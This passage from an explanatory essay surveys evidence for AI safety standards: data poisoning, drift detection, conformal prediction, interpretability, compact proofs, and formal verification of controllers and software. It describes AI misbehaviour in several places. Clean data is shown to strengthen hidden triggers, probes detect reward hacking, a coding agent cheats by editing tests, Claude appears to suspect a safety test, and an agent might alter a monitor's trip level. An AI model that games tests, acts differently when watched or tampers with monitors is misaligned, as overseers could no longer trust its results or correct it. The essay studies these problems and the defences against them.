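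A further problem is that the effect of one dataset can depend on another. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, told the language model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German, then had it continue 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A fresh copy of the model trained only on these lists never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 lists to the training data, written for other users without the German instruction, the model gave German answers to 72 per cent of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

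A model can pick up traits from unrelated text written by a copy of itself, which explains how number lists could pass on German. Clarke and colleagues suggest why clean data strengthens the effect. In the 5,000 lists, the name and the number task always occur together, and training tends to link German to the task, so German does not appear in ordinary conversation. The clean lists have the same task without German, which leaves only the name to link it to.

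The effect also occurs with visible and more harmful behaviour. Clarke and colleagues trained the model on examples of cheating under a prompt that gave it the sole goal of passing the grading script. Adding clean examples under an ordinary prompt raised the rate of misaligned answers under the cheating prompt from 6.7 to 15.7 per cent. The rate under the ordinary prompt did not change. In a small image classifier, clean data raised the success rate of a hidden trigger from 9.8 to 60.5 per cent.

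An auditor could read all 5,000 lists, or train a test model on them, and find nothing wrong. A standard that relies on data checks should therefore cover the whole training mixture, including which models wrote it, and should also require tests of the finished model. Clean data can weaken a trigger if the data includes that trigger. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) reports that pairing some clean answers with the triggering prompt reduced the unwanted trait in every setup. The researchers had chosen that prompt themselves, but a developer facing an attacker would first have to find the trigger.

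### A declared operating domain

Since nobody can guarantee good behaviour on every input, a standard can require the developer to declare an operating domain, meaning the conditions in which the system is meant to work and for which there is evidence. A driving system's domain might list road types, speeds, light levels and weather, while a chatbot's might list languages, tasks and connected tools. The developer then has to show that the test data represents the whole domain, including rare conditions.

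The declaration fails if it leaves out a condition that matters. If it listed the weather but not the camera, images from a new lens would count as familiar. The resulting errors would cluster inside the declared domain, and someone could find the cluster only by recording the conditions of each error.

The inputs the network receives in use can also drift away from the test data while every listed condition still holds. To check for this, the developer can train a second classifier to tell test inputs from recent ones. Suppose it is right 70 per cent of the time on inputs it was not trained on, drawn equally from both groups. Then d in the second assumption above is at least 0.4, because no classifier can be right more than (1 + d)/2 of the time. A result near 50 per cent is less conclusive, since a better classifier might still find a difference.

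### Detecting inputs outside the domain

Users will sometimes submit inputs outside the declared domain, so the system needs a detector that scores how unusual each input is and flags those above a threshold. Bensalem and colleagues propose one such detector, which uses boxes around a network's internal values.

The developer can use a held-out sample to bound how often the detector flags familiar inputs. They can't bound the share of unfamiliar inputs it misses in the same way, because nobody knows which unfamiliar inputs will arrive. Testing the detector on snow gives evidence about snow but not about floods. An input can also trigger bad behaviour without being unusual, as a prompt from someone called Michael might.

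False alarms are easy to see because they raise the share of flagged inputs. A missed input produces no signal, so the operator has to find misses by drawing a random sample of accepted inputs and having people check the system's answers to them.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction makes a model return a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. Lamb and colleagues class it among the methods that obtain guarantees by calibrating on held-out data. It works with any classifier:

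- Collect n new examples with known answers.
- Give each a score of 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the correct answer.
- Sort the scores and let q be the one in position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where α is the permitted error rate and the brackets mean rounding up.
- For a new input, return every answer with a score of at most q.

If C(X) is this set for a new input X and Y is the correct answer, then:

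1 − α ≤ P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1)

The proof requires only that the new example comes from the same source as the calibration examples, so that its score is equally likely to fall in any position among theirs. The upper limit also requires that no two scores are equal. With 999 examples and α = 0.05, q is the 950th smallest score. If that score is 0.8, the model returns every answer it gives a probability of at least 0.2, and this set contains the right answer between 95 and 95.1 per cent of the time.

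This probability is an average over inputs and over possible calibration samples, so a road classifier could meet the target and still fail every time at night. A standard can require separate calibration for groups that matter, but someone has to specify those groups. The method also fits open-ended text poorly, because a chatbot cannot list all its possible answers. It suits a guardrail better, because the system can send a case to a person when the set contains both "allow" and "block".

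If the source of the inputs changes, the guarantee no longer applies. Larger prediction sets can be an early sign of this change, but a model that is confidently wrong on unfamiliar inputs will return small sets that omit the right answer. Checking recent sets against correct labels is more reliable. If the right answer is missing from 100 of 1,000 recent sets instead of about 50, the operator needs to recalibrate the system or stop using it on those inputs.

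### Fallback behaviour

Flagging an input helps only if the system then does something safer. It might refuse, ask a person, slow a vehicle down or hand control to a simpler program with proven limits on its behaviour. The right choice depends on the situation. Stopping is safe in a car park but can kill on a motorway, and a medical chatbot that refuses to answer may delay help in an emergency. The developer should therefore specify the fallback for each part of the domain and test it with inputs that trigger it.

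Human review has limited capacity. If a service handles a million requests a day and flags 1 per cent for review, reviewing them at two minutes each takes more than 300 hours a day. When reviewers fall behind, the queue grows or they start approving cases without reading them. An operator can detect unread approvals by adding cases with known answers to the queue and measuring how many the reviewers get wrong.

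## Using interpretability as evidence

In the coin game, an explanation of how the network chose its moves could show whether it had learned to get the coin or to run to the right, before anyone thought of moving the coin. Interpretability could therefore give an assessor a reason to expect safe behaviour in untested conditions, or a warning that a model behaves well for the wrong reason. But an explanation can be plausible and false, and even a true one may leave out the part of the network that causes a failure.

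### The main methods

Most methods start from activations, the numbers that a network's nodes output for a given input. The simplest tool is a probe. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes one way to build a probe, by running the model on many texts about cats, averaging the activations, and treating the average as the "cat" direction. If a new activation points strongly in that direction, the model is probably processing something about cats. In September 2026, the interpretability company Goodfire reported in *Models know when they’re reward hacking* that it had built probes for reward hacking, where a model cheats to earn a high score. Such a probe can also respond to something that merely accompanies cheating, such as a type of task where cheating is common.

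Single nodes often seem to respond to several unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder, a second network, is meant to separate these concepts by rewriting each activation as a combination of a few "features" from a large dictionary. By 2025 this method had disappointed many researchers. Astral Codex Ten recounts that different teams got different dictionaries for the same model, and that a feature that seemed to mean "God" could respond to text with no logical connection to religion. Common quality scores can also look good for an untrained network with random weights, so a developer who reports such scores should include a random network for comparison.

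A circuit is a set of connected parts that together produce a behaviour. Finding one means tracing how information passes from one feature or layer to the next.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for turning activations into text. The method trains two copies of a language model together. One describes an activation in words, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training rewards both for an accurate reconstruction.

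Such descriptions can affect how much weight a safety test deserves. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports on a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding. Claude never wrote that it suspected a test, but 16 per cent of the descriptions showed signs of suspicion, compared with less than 1 per cent in ordinary conversations. If the descriptions are right, good behaviour in the test is weaker evidence of how Claude will behave in use.

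The descriptions are sometimes wrong because training rewards reconstruction rather than truth. Some mentioned phrases that were not in the original text. An engineer can catch such an error by rereading the text, but a false statement about the model's reasoning is much harder to check.

These tools also change quickly, so a standard that named a particular one would soon be out of date. For example, the Jacobian lens is a recent method for reading out the concepts in a model's middle layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved on it mostly by discarding groups of activations that gave poor results.

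### Testing an explanation by changing the network

An explanation is faithful if it describes what produces the network's behaviour. To test this, researchers change the part of the network the explanation refers to and check whether the behaviour changes as predicted.

Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, studied why Claude 3.5 Haiku gives wrong answers to users who seem to intend harm. The model correctly answered all 129 two-option questions in a test. When the researchers added a statement of harmful intent to each question, accuracy fell to 48.1 per cent, about what guessing would give. They traced the fall to the attention layers, which control how much information the model takes from each earlier token. Features that detect harm interacted with a refusal feature, and the model paid less attention to the correct option. Suppressing that one feature raised accuracy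 to 93 per cent.

This is much stronger evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the supposed cause and the effect largely disappeared. The change recovered about 87 per cent of the lost accuracy, so the explanation is incomplete or the suppression was imperfect. An assessor would also want to see that suppressing other features by the same amount does not also restore accuracy. The result covers only one type of question, so the model could withhold answers by another mechanism on other types.

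Researchers can also test an explanation by ablation, which means removing the parts of the network that are unimportant according to the explanation. If the behaviour remains, those parts were not necessary for it on the inputs tested. They could still matter on other inputs, which is a limitation of any test on a sample.

### From an explanation to a proof

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, turned ablation into a method of proof. They assume that the unexplained parts take whatever values would do the most damage, instead of removing them. Any answer that is still correct under this assumption counts towards a proved minimum accuracy.

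Researchers trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each model has a single attention layer, represents each number as 32 values and has about 8,300 parameters. On average, the models are right on 99.92 per cent of all possible inputs.

The models solve the task by giving larger numbers more attention. A number's share grows by a factor of about 3.4 for every increase of one. The models then copy the numbers in proportion to their shares. For the input 10, 12, 40, 41, about 77 per cent of the attention goes to 41 and 23 per cent to 40, so 41 gets the highest score.

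The model has only 64⁴ possible inputs, about 17 million, so a computer can run it on all of them and find its exact accuracy. But if the input were a list of ten numbers, there would be more than 10¹⁸ possibilities. Gross and colleagues therefore used their explanation to look for shorter proofs.

One proof splits the model's calculation into where the attention goes, what the model copies, and a direct path that bypasses attention. It shows that models of this design answer an input correctly if they answer certain simpler inputs correctly. These simpler inputs contain only the original's largest number, its last number and at most one other. For 5, 20, 41, 12, they include 5, 5, 41, 12 and 20, 20, 41, 12. The work then grows with the cube of the vocabulary size and only slowly with the length of the list.

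They relied more heavily on the explanation to shorten the proof further. Numbers well below the largest get almost no attention, so a proof can group them and assume the worst case for what the model copies from them. The table shows each proof's estimated number of arithmetic operations and the average accuracy it guarantees.

| Proof | Operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ | 99.92% |
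| Check simpler inputs | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Group small numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Group small numbers, cruder sums | 2 million | 34.9% |
| Group small numbers, simplify direct path | 2 million | 63.3% |
| Same, with a cruder limit on the remainder | 2 million | 0.0003% |

The 95.3 per cent proof cannot confirm a further 4.6 per cent of inputs that the model gets right, so a shorter proof does not mean that the model is less accurate.

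### How unexplained parts loosen the bound

The last four proofs take about the same amount of computation, so the large differences between them come from how they handle what the explanation leaves out. The cruder sums minimise two quantities separately even though both depend on the same number, the same error that arose from using interval bounds on the two-node network. Gross and colleagues knew from their explanation which parts depend mainly on one number, so they could combine those parts before minimising.

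The direct path contributes very little to the answers. One proof replaced it with a simple approximation and set a limit on the remainder. With a standard limit based on the remainder's overall size, the proof could confirm only about 57 of the 17 million inputs. The answer depends only on the difference between two scores, and limiting how much the remainder can change that difference raised the proved accuracy to 63.3 per cent.

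Small errors can also multiply. The matrix that determines attention is the product of four other matrices. It closely matches the explanation, with a main component about 620 times larger than the next. But when the researchers simplified each of the four matrices separately, they had to allow for the worst possible combination of the four errors. The resulting bound on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, so the proof guaranteed almost nothing.

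Gross and colleagues call these leftovers structureless because they know of no pattern in how the errors combine. The sum of 100 unrelated errors of size 1 is typically about 10, but a proof must allow for 100 unless it can rule that out. These models have one layer, and the problem is likely to be worse in a language model with dozens of layers.

Among proofs of the same length, the bound was tighter for models whose attention matched the simple pattern more closely, so the looseness of a bound is evidence about the explanation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore recommends using compact proofs to grade explanations, since an accurate explanation tightens the bound and a simple one shortens the proof. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) used compact proofs to compare rival explanations of networks that combine elements of a mathematical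 group, and its own explanation gave tighter bounds with shorter proofs.

Gross and colleagues' models also lacked the ordinary layers of nodes that most transformers have between their attention layers. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) extended the approach to such layers in networks that add numbers the way hours add on a clock. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) focuses instead on circuits, and aims to discover them automatically with provable guarantees.

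Unlike a local robustness guarantee, a compact proof covers every possible input. The method also works for measures other than accuracy, so a developer could in principle prove a limit on how often a model gives a forbidden output. But this requires a definition of "forbidden" and an explanation of the model good enough to give a useful bound. So far, the method has worked on small networks doing mathematical exercises.

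### Estimates instead of proofs

Gross and colleagues suggest that future work could assume typical errors instead of the worst ones. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded their project, is pursuing this idea through heuristic explanations. Its researchers assume that parts of a calculation are independent unless they have reason to think otherwise, and then estimate what the network will usually do, without a formal guarantee.

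For example, suppose the input to the two-node network f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) follows a standard normal distribution. Each node then has an average output of about 0.40 and a variance of about 0.34. Adding the averages gives 0.80, which is the correct average for f. Adding the variances gives 0.68, but this is valid only if the nodes are uncorrelated. The true variance is 0.36, because the two nodes are never on together. Including that fact in the calculation corrects the estimate.

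*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an essay by an ARC researcher, describes an algorithm that works layer by layer to estimate the average output of a network with random weights. It is more efficient than running the network on random inputs. ARC conjectures that for every network design, some method of this kind does at least as well as sampling, on average over random weights. It calls this conjecture the matching sampling principle.

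ARC does not allow its methods to assume that untested behaviour resembles tested behaviour. This matters for a model that behaves well only during tests, because its answers would not reveal the bad behaviour, but whatever produces it must still be somewhere in the weights. The methods would use an explanation of the network, which does not have to make sense to a person. ARC's *Competing with sampling* describes one that would be written in a formal language and might be as large and incomprehensible as the network. An algorithm would use it to estimate the network's behaviour.

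The main argument for giving up proof concerns rare failures. Sampling needs about three billion trials without a failure to support an upper limit of one in a billion on the failure rate, whereas a calculation from the weights might estimate such a rate without any observed failures. Such a calculation would also avoid the build-up of worst-case errors that ruined the shortest proofs. *Low probability estimation*, a talk by ARC's Jacob Hilton, presents some early evidence from language models that methods using a model's internals beat simple sampling at estimating the probability of rare outputs.

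The argument against using these estimates as evidence is that nobody can say how wrong they might be. An assessor can check an estimate against sampling only where failures are common enough to sample, and agreement at a failure rate of 1 per cent is little evidence of accuracy at one in a billion. Independence is also a more natural assumption for random weights than for trained ones, because training adjusts the weights to work together. ARC expects that a better explanation would correct any estimate that fails, but someone relying on the estimate may have no way of knowing that it has failed.

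According to the essay, ARC does not fully understand any non-trivial example of how to find structure in a network and use it to correct an estimate. A related hope is to detect when a model gives a good answer for the wrong reason, but nobody has yet turned this into a precise mathematical conjecture.

Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing useful beyond what the program does. If a network's structure could be hidden in its weights in the same way, analysing the finished model would be hopeless. ARC therefore plans to record the structure as it forms during training. Assessors who receive only the finished model could not do this, so a standard that relied on such estimates would have to give them access to training.

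A critic commenting on *A Bird's Eye View of ARC's Research* would prefer a less ambitious programme that improves and tests the assumptions behind such analyses, without presenting them as the foundation for a universal theory. Such a programme would be more useful for a standard in the near term, because assessors could use each tested assumption even if the larger theory failed.

### The change of priorities in December 2026

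Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in an essay that recent breakthroughs had convinced him interpretability was on the right track, though the field would have to move fast to mature in time. The company's interpretability team later announced, on 3 December 2026, that it had shifted its focus away from fully explaining neural networks. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that the team now favours work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

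One reason is that a model's written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what it is doing. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The team also has to investigate real misbehaviour, including cyberattacks by AI systems on people and computer systems.

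Lindsey writes that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proven difficult to produce, while translating activations into text is proving tractable. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools in production, but the team says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Google DeepMind's interpretability team described a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

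Some researchers still expect to explain neural networks completely. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued that networks are much easier to read than most of the field believes. In 2023 he had interpreted only 1.7 per cent of the nodes in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, he now estimates that about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. His preliminary estimate for the newer Qwen3-32B is about 90 per cent, with 2 to 4 per cent not yet understood. *I Can See Everything*, a commentary that quotes his essay at length, cautions that the 1.7 and 90 per cent figures are not directly comparable. Cammarata also thinks that explaining a whole network may be easier than explaining one part, because each node that researchers understand narrows the possible roles of the others.

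IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, finds the work interesting but thinks it defines a single meaning too loosely. He also doubts that describing the nodes would guarantee a complete picture. A node that detects pointed objects could form part of a harmful plan when active together with a node for socks. The compact proofs support his caution, because parts that barely affected the models' answers still made Gross and colleagues' bound much looser.

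ARC is also still aiming for full explanations, but ones meant for algorithms to use. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), its executive director calls the plan a gamble and puts the chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time at about 10 per cent. The plan's riskiest assumption is that explaining what a network has learned is not much harder than training the network. He thinks that if the plan is going to fail, there is a significant chance ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

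### What an assessor could check today

A developer can still present interpretability evidence in a form that an assessor can test. Suppose a company uses a probe to catch a coding agent that cheats by editing the tests its program is supposed to pass. The company could claim that, for a named version of the agent, the probe flags at least 90 per cent of the sessions in which the agent edits a test and at most 1 per cent of the others. "We understand why the agent cheats" would be too vague to check. Even the specified accuracy may not be good enough in practice, because if the agent cheats in one session in 1,000, the probe could raise about 11 false alarms for every cheat it catches.

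The developer should also test whether suppressing the direction that the probe measures reduces cheating. If it does, and equally large changes in random directions do not, the direction is probably part of the cause. If the agent cheats as often as before, the probe may still be a useful detector, but the developer should not present it as an explanation. Such a probe would also be more likely to stop working when the tasks change.

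To measure how often a method misses faults, testers need models whose faults they already know. Anthropic trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to have a hidden motivation behind dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. An automated auditor with no access to the training data then tried to identify the motivation. It succeeded in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts when it could read text descriptions of the model's activations, and in less than 3 per cent with other tools. The descriptions helped, but an audit of this kind that finds nothing would be weak evidence of safety, because even with them the auditor missed the motivation in at least 85 per cent of attempts.

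A developer would need many planted faults to support a strong claim. If a method detects all 30 independently planted faults, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on its miss rate is still about 10 per cent. This limit applies only to faults like the planted ones, and faults that arise by accident in training may be harder to find.

Finally, the developer should state how much of the behaviour persists after the intervention, which types of input nobody tested and which parts of the network nobody examined. For text descriptions, the list of unexamined parts will usually be long, because describing one activation takes hundreds of tokens, which makes it impractical to cover every token of a long transcript. If the developer records which activations it skipped, the assessor can choose some of them to check.

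## Proving what surrounds the network

A developer who can prove very little about a network may still be able to prove that the system containing it is safe. The network proposes actions, and simpler software or hardware with known properties limits their effects. This approach comes from control engineering, which has methods for proving that a machine stays within limits for as long as it runs.

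### Certificates for a water tank

Suppose a network controls the water level in a tank. Let x be the height of the water above its target level in metres, so x is negative when the water is below the target. The tank overflows at x = 5 and runs dry at x = −5. Once a minute, the network receives x and outputs a change f(x), and the level moves steadily to x + f(x) over the next minute.

A proof that the next level is safe covers only one minute. To cover all later minutes, engineers use a certificate, a function of the system's state with properties they can check for a single step. A Lyapunov function is a certificate that the system approaches its target. It is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and falls at every step. For a controller that halves the distance to the target each minute, with f(x) = −0.5x, V(x) = x² is a Lyapunov function. V falls to a quarter of its value each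 minute, and water that starts 4 metres too high is 2 metres too high after one minute and 1 metre too high after two.

A trained network will not follow such a neat formula, but the same V works if the distance shrinks by at least a tenth every minute. For positive x, this means:

−1.9x ≤ f(x) ≤ −0.1x

Bound propagation can prove this property because the property only limits the network's output over a range of inputs. The permitted range of outputs becomes very narrow near the target, so an engineer might prove the property only for water levels more than 5 centimetres away. Water that starts 4 metres too high would then come within 5 centimetres of the target in at most 42 minutes.

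If the tank only has to avoid overflowing or running dry, a barrier certificate is enough. This is a function B that meets three conditions:

- B(x) ≤ 0 at every permitted starting level
- B(x) > 0 at every unsafe level
- if B is at most 0 now, it is still at most 0 after the next step

Suppose the water always starts within 4 metres of the target, and let B(x) = x² − 16. The third condition then requires x + f(x) to lie between −4 and 4 whenever x does. If this condition holds, the water never gets more than 4 metres from the target. A network that always outputs zero meets the condition, although it never corrects the level. But if rain can add up to 0.3 metres a minute, x + f(x) must be at most 3.7, and the same network fails because water 4 metres above the target could rise to 4.3.

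A certificate is easy to guess for a tank but not for a power grid with thousands of interacting quantities. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* describes training a second network to act as the certificate. The training does not have to be reliable, because a separate program checks the result and returns a counterexample if a condition fails. However, the checker has to prove a property of both networks together, so the method works only for networks that verifiers can handle.

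### A backup controller

Both certificates for the tank depend on f, so the engineer needs a new proof whenever someone retrains the network. Adding a monitor and a simple backup controller avoids this. Suppose the pump and the rain together can raise the water by at most 0.5 metres a minute, whatever the network does. The monitor reads the level once a minute. If the water is 3.5 metres or more above the target, the backup controller takes over, stops the pump and opens a drain large enough for the heaviest rain. This takes up to a minute. In the worst case:

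- the level is just below 3.5 metres at one reading, so the network stays in control
- it is just below 4 metres at the next reading, and the backup takes over
- it is just below 4.5 metres a minute later and has stopped rising

The tank overflows at 5 metres, a level this system can never reach. The proof requires no assumptions about the network, so it would hold even if an attacker had trained it. A developer can therefore replace the network without repeating the proof, which would be a great advantage under a standard for products that change every few weeks.

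The proof depends on the rest of the equipment. With a new pump that can raise the water by 1 metre a minute, the level could reach 5.5 metres. A second level sensor protects against a faulty reading, but only if the two sensors fail for unrelated reasons. If each fails on one day in 1,000, both fail on the same day about once in a million days. If lightning can destroy both, the rate may be much closer to one day in 1,000.

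The network must also be unable to interfere with the monitor. This matters little for a tank controller, but an AI agent with access to the same computer might be able to change the trip level. Proofs about the operating system can rule this out. Ammann cites a US military research programme in which verified components, including a small operating-system core called seL4, withstood sustained attacks by testers on systems that included a manned helicopter.

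A backup controller makes the system safe but does not make it useful. A bad network would keep triggering the monitor, and the water would rarely be at the right level. The method also requires a safe state that the backup can always reach in time, and an aircraft in crowded airspace may not have one.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose extending this approach to advanced AI. Their 17 authors include Yoshua Bengio and the AI researchers Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro. A "guaranteed safe" system has three components:

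- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world
- a safety specification, which describes which effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which produces a proof or bound that others can audit

For the tank, the world model consists of the maximum rate at which the water can rise and the time the backup needs to act. The specification is that the tank never overflows. A world model is necessary because most safety requirements concern outcomes, such as avoiding a collision, rather than outputs, such as an ACAS Xu network's advisory.

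If S is the specification and W is the set of world models that engineers consider possible, the resulting claim can take this form:

for every world model w in W, P(the system violates S, according to w) ≤ p

A proof that the system never violates S is the case where p = 0. Dalrymple and colleagues also accept an estimate of p that approaches a true upper bound as the verifier uses more computing power. This is weaker than a formal guarantee because the estimate could be too low at any given time.

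The claim also depends on how engineers treat their uncertainty about the world. Suppose they have two models of a chemical plant. In one, an AI controller has a one-in-a-million chance of causing an accident each year, and in the other, the chance is one in 100. If they think the second model has a 1 per cent chance of being right, the overall risk is about one in 10,000. If they have no basis for that 1 per cent, they can claim only the worst case of one in 100. Dalrymple and colleagues want world models that can handle both kinds of uncertainty.

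Their main argument for this approach is that testing cannot support strong claims about capable systems. OpenAI and others evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got round its safety measures within a day of its release. A system might also recognise a test and behave differently during it. Even if it doesn't, the results can become outdated. For example, human drivers may become more aggressive around self-driving cars once they are used to them.

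Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI to bridges. About a quarter of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but better engineering theory later reduced the rate to less than 0.4 per cent per decade. This improvement is good evidence for mathematical modelling but weaker evidence for proof, because structural engineers estimate loads and add safety margins rather than proving that a bridge will stand.

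### Whether the world model can be good enough

The world model in a guaranteed safe system must, by definition, include every future effect that matters to the specification. Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that this is unrealistic for the most serious AI threats.

Dickson's basic objection is that proofs apply to symbols, not to physical objects. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used a tool called PropCheck to prove that its landing software would not fail because of its own bugs. The proof did not cover the physical landing or a defective transistor in the computer. According to figures Dickson cites, about half of Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for about 20 per cent of the risk. Perfect software would therefore lower the failure rate only from about 50 to 40 per cent.

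Living things are much harder to model than spacecraft. Dickson argues that predicting exactly how a new virus would affect a person requires simulating the virus and the whole body for years. One of the most advanced simulations in 2022 covered a single, unusually simple cell for 20 minutes of simulated time, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Predicting whether a chatbot's answer will mislead people would require a model of whoever reads it.

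An accurate model would also need accurate data about the starting conditions. By 2024, Google researchers had spent years mapping a human brain and had covered about a millionth of it, and the data took up 1.4 petabytes.

Omohundro replies that engineers can design systems to be easy to verify, so they don't have to verify every possible system. For machines that make DNA, he suggests that a biosafety board approve a list of safe sequences. The proof then only has to show that the machine makes nothing else, which requires no model of the human body. Another critic of Dickson's essay complains that it attacks a far more ambitious proposal than checking what a DNA machine produces.

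The approved list answers Dickson's objection for this machine, but the proof no longer shows that a sequence is harmless. The board has to judge that, and it could be wrong. The proof also doesn't apply to machines that lack the check.

Omohundro also argues that known physics already describes everything in ordinary experience. This is a weaker reply, because nobody can use the laws of particle physics to calculate how a person will behave. Engineers mostly rely on approximations tested by experiment.

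A better reply is that the definition allows a world model to overestimate what might happen. The proof about the tank needed an upper limit on how fast the water could rise, but no theory of how water flows. Such crude limits are useful if the system stays safe under everything they allow. They don't work for a chatbot's effects on its readers, because any realistic limit on what people might do would allow serious harm.

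The same difficulty can arise without people or biology. A developer can prove that a program never writes outside its own memory, but proving that its ordinary requests will never trigger an unknown bug in someone else's database is much harder, because the proof would have to cover that database too.

Omohundro says his goal is to protect infrastructure from AI attacks, not to prove that an AI system has good intentions. He proposes gatekeepers, programs that let an AI system's action take effect only if the action comes with a valid proof that it meets the specification. Checking a proof takes little computation even if finding it is hard, so the gatekeeper can be a small program that people trust. However, a sufficiently capable system might find a way to act where there is no gatekeeper.

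### ARIA's change of plan

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) took up this idea in its Safeguarded AI programme. According to Ammann, who directs the programme, the original 2024 plan was to show that frontier AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that developers should deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers.

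By May 2026, frontier AI had advanced faster than ARIA expected, so the agency moved £18 million from fine-tuning models to building tools for mathematical modelling and proof. ARIA also considered timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before, and decided to concentrate on making society more resilient. It cancelled the programme's machine-learning strand and opened its applications strand to software-only projects, starting with cybersecurity.

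The tools are meant for many AI agents working in parallel. In one planned system, agents could add a theorem to a shared database only if they supply a proof that the database can check. Ammann expects that as AI writes more proofs, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, so another part of the programme develops ways for people to review these.

Anyone drafting a standard now should not count on an international agreement to make developers use gatekeepers, although the new plan is not evidence that gatekeepers fail technically.

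### Proofs written by AI

Proofs about large programs used to require a huge amount of labour. Those for seL4 and CompCert, a verified compiler, each took many person-years. AI has sharply reduced the labour needed. Theorem, a company that develops AI for program verification, used it to translate all 1,276 statements in a textbook from one proof language to another with about two days of human effort, compared with an estimated 2.75 years without AI. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* presented the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem. Claude wrote the proof in 11 days, working largely on its own. It is 13 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step.

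A month later, Anthropic and Theorem applied the same ability to ordinary software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs reuse. According to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026), the libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests widely used software by fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes.

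RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* describes how the method worked:

- Claude turned existing fuzz tests into mathematical specifications. A test that tries many inputs became a statement about every input that meets certain conditions.
- Claude then wrote proofs that 239 entry points, the functions through which other programs use the libraries, would not crash under those conditions. The proofs came to about 180 million lines, and a typical one had about 600,000.
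- A separate program, the proof checker Rocq, confirmed that the proofs matched the specifications, so nobody had to read them.

The proofs are about the compiled machine code that the computer runs, so a compiler error could not invalidate them. Claude also found bugs that years of testing had missed, then fixed them and proved the corrected versions. One bug in an image decoder appeared only with about 64 megabytes of input and more than 2 gigabytes of memory. Another could make a program write outside its permitted memory while decompressing a file.

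The guarantees apply only to the stated properties, inputs and assumptions. For example, a decompression library that never crashes could still produce the wrong file. The work also covered only self-contained, single-threaded programs compiled for RISC-V processors and running in a mathematical model of Linux. Many real programs run several threads at once, so events can happen in many more possible orders.

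Bugs can also remain in the parts that nobody verified. *lean-zip* is a compression program with a proof that decompressing a file always restores the original. *Who Watches the Watchers* describes an experiment in which a Claude agent spent a weekend attacking the program with more than 105 million fuzzing runs. The proof held, and the agent found no memory faults in the verified code. But users were still exposed to two bugs that it found elsewhere. One was a memory fault in the software that runs Lean programs, and it affected every version of Lean. The other was a flaw in an unverified part of *lean-zip* that an attacker could use to make the program stop responding.

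### Proofs about the computers that run AI

A standard could apply formal methods to the software that stores and runs a model. Proving that nobody can read the weights without the right key, for example, would not require understanding the weights, because this is a property of the software. According to Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026), a RAND Corporation study in June examined whether formal methods could meaningfully secure the infrastructure that AI runs on.

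An assessor also needs to know that the model in use is the one that passed the assessment. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes a way to prove this. The provider publishes a 6.5-megabyte cryptographic commitment to the model's weights. FlashProve then proves, for each reply, that the committed model generated it, and a customer can check the proof without having the weights.

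The prototype's developers tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters. For a request of 1,024 tokens, the proof is about 19 megabytes, and a customer can check it in about 17 seconds. But generating the proof takes about 72 times as much GPU time as running the model normally, so a provider would probably use it for spot checks. The developers also do not promise that the running program, the protocol they verified in Lean and their paper all match.

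FlashProve works at a far larger scale than any network verifier because it proves something much easier: that the computer ran the model correctly on one input. If the model gives a dangerous answer, FlashProve can still prove that the answer came from the model.

### Why software benefits more than networks

Making proofs easier to produce is most useful when people already know what to prove. Almost every program should avoid crashing or writing outside its memory, so engineers can apply the same specifications to thousands of libraries. Nobody has a comparable specification for a chatbot, because there is no agreed formal definition of harm.

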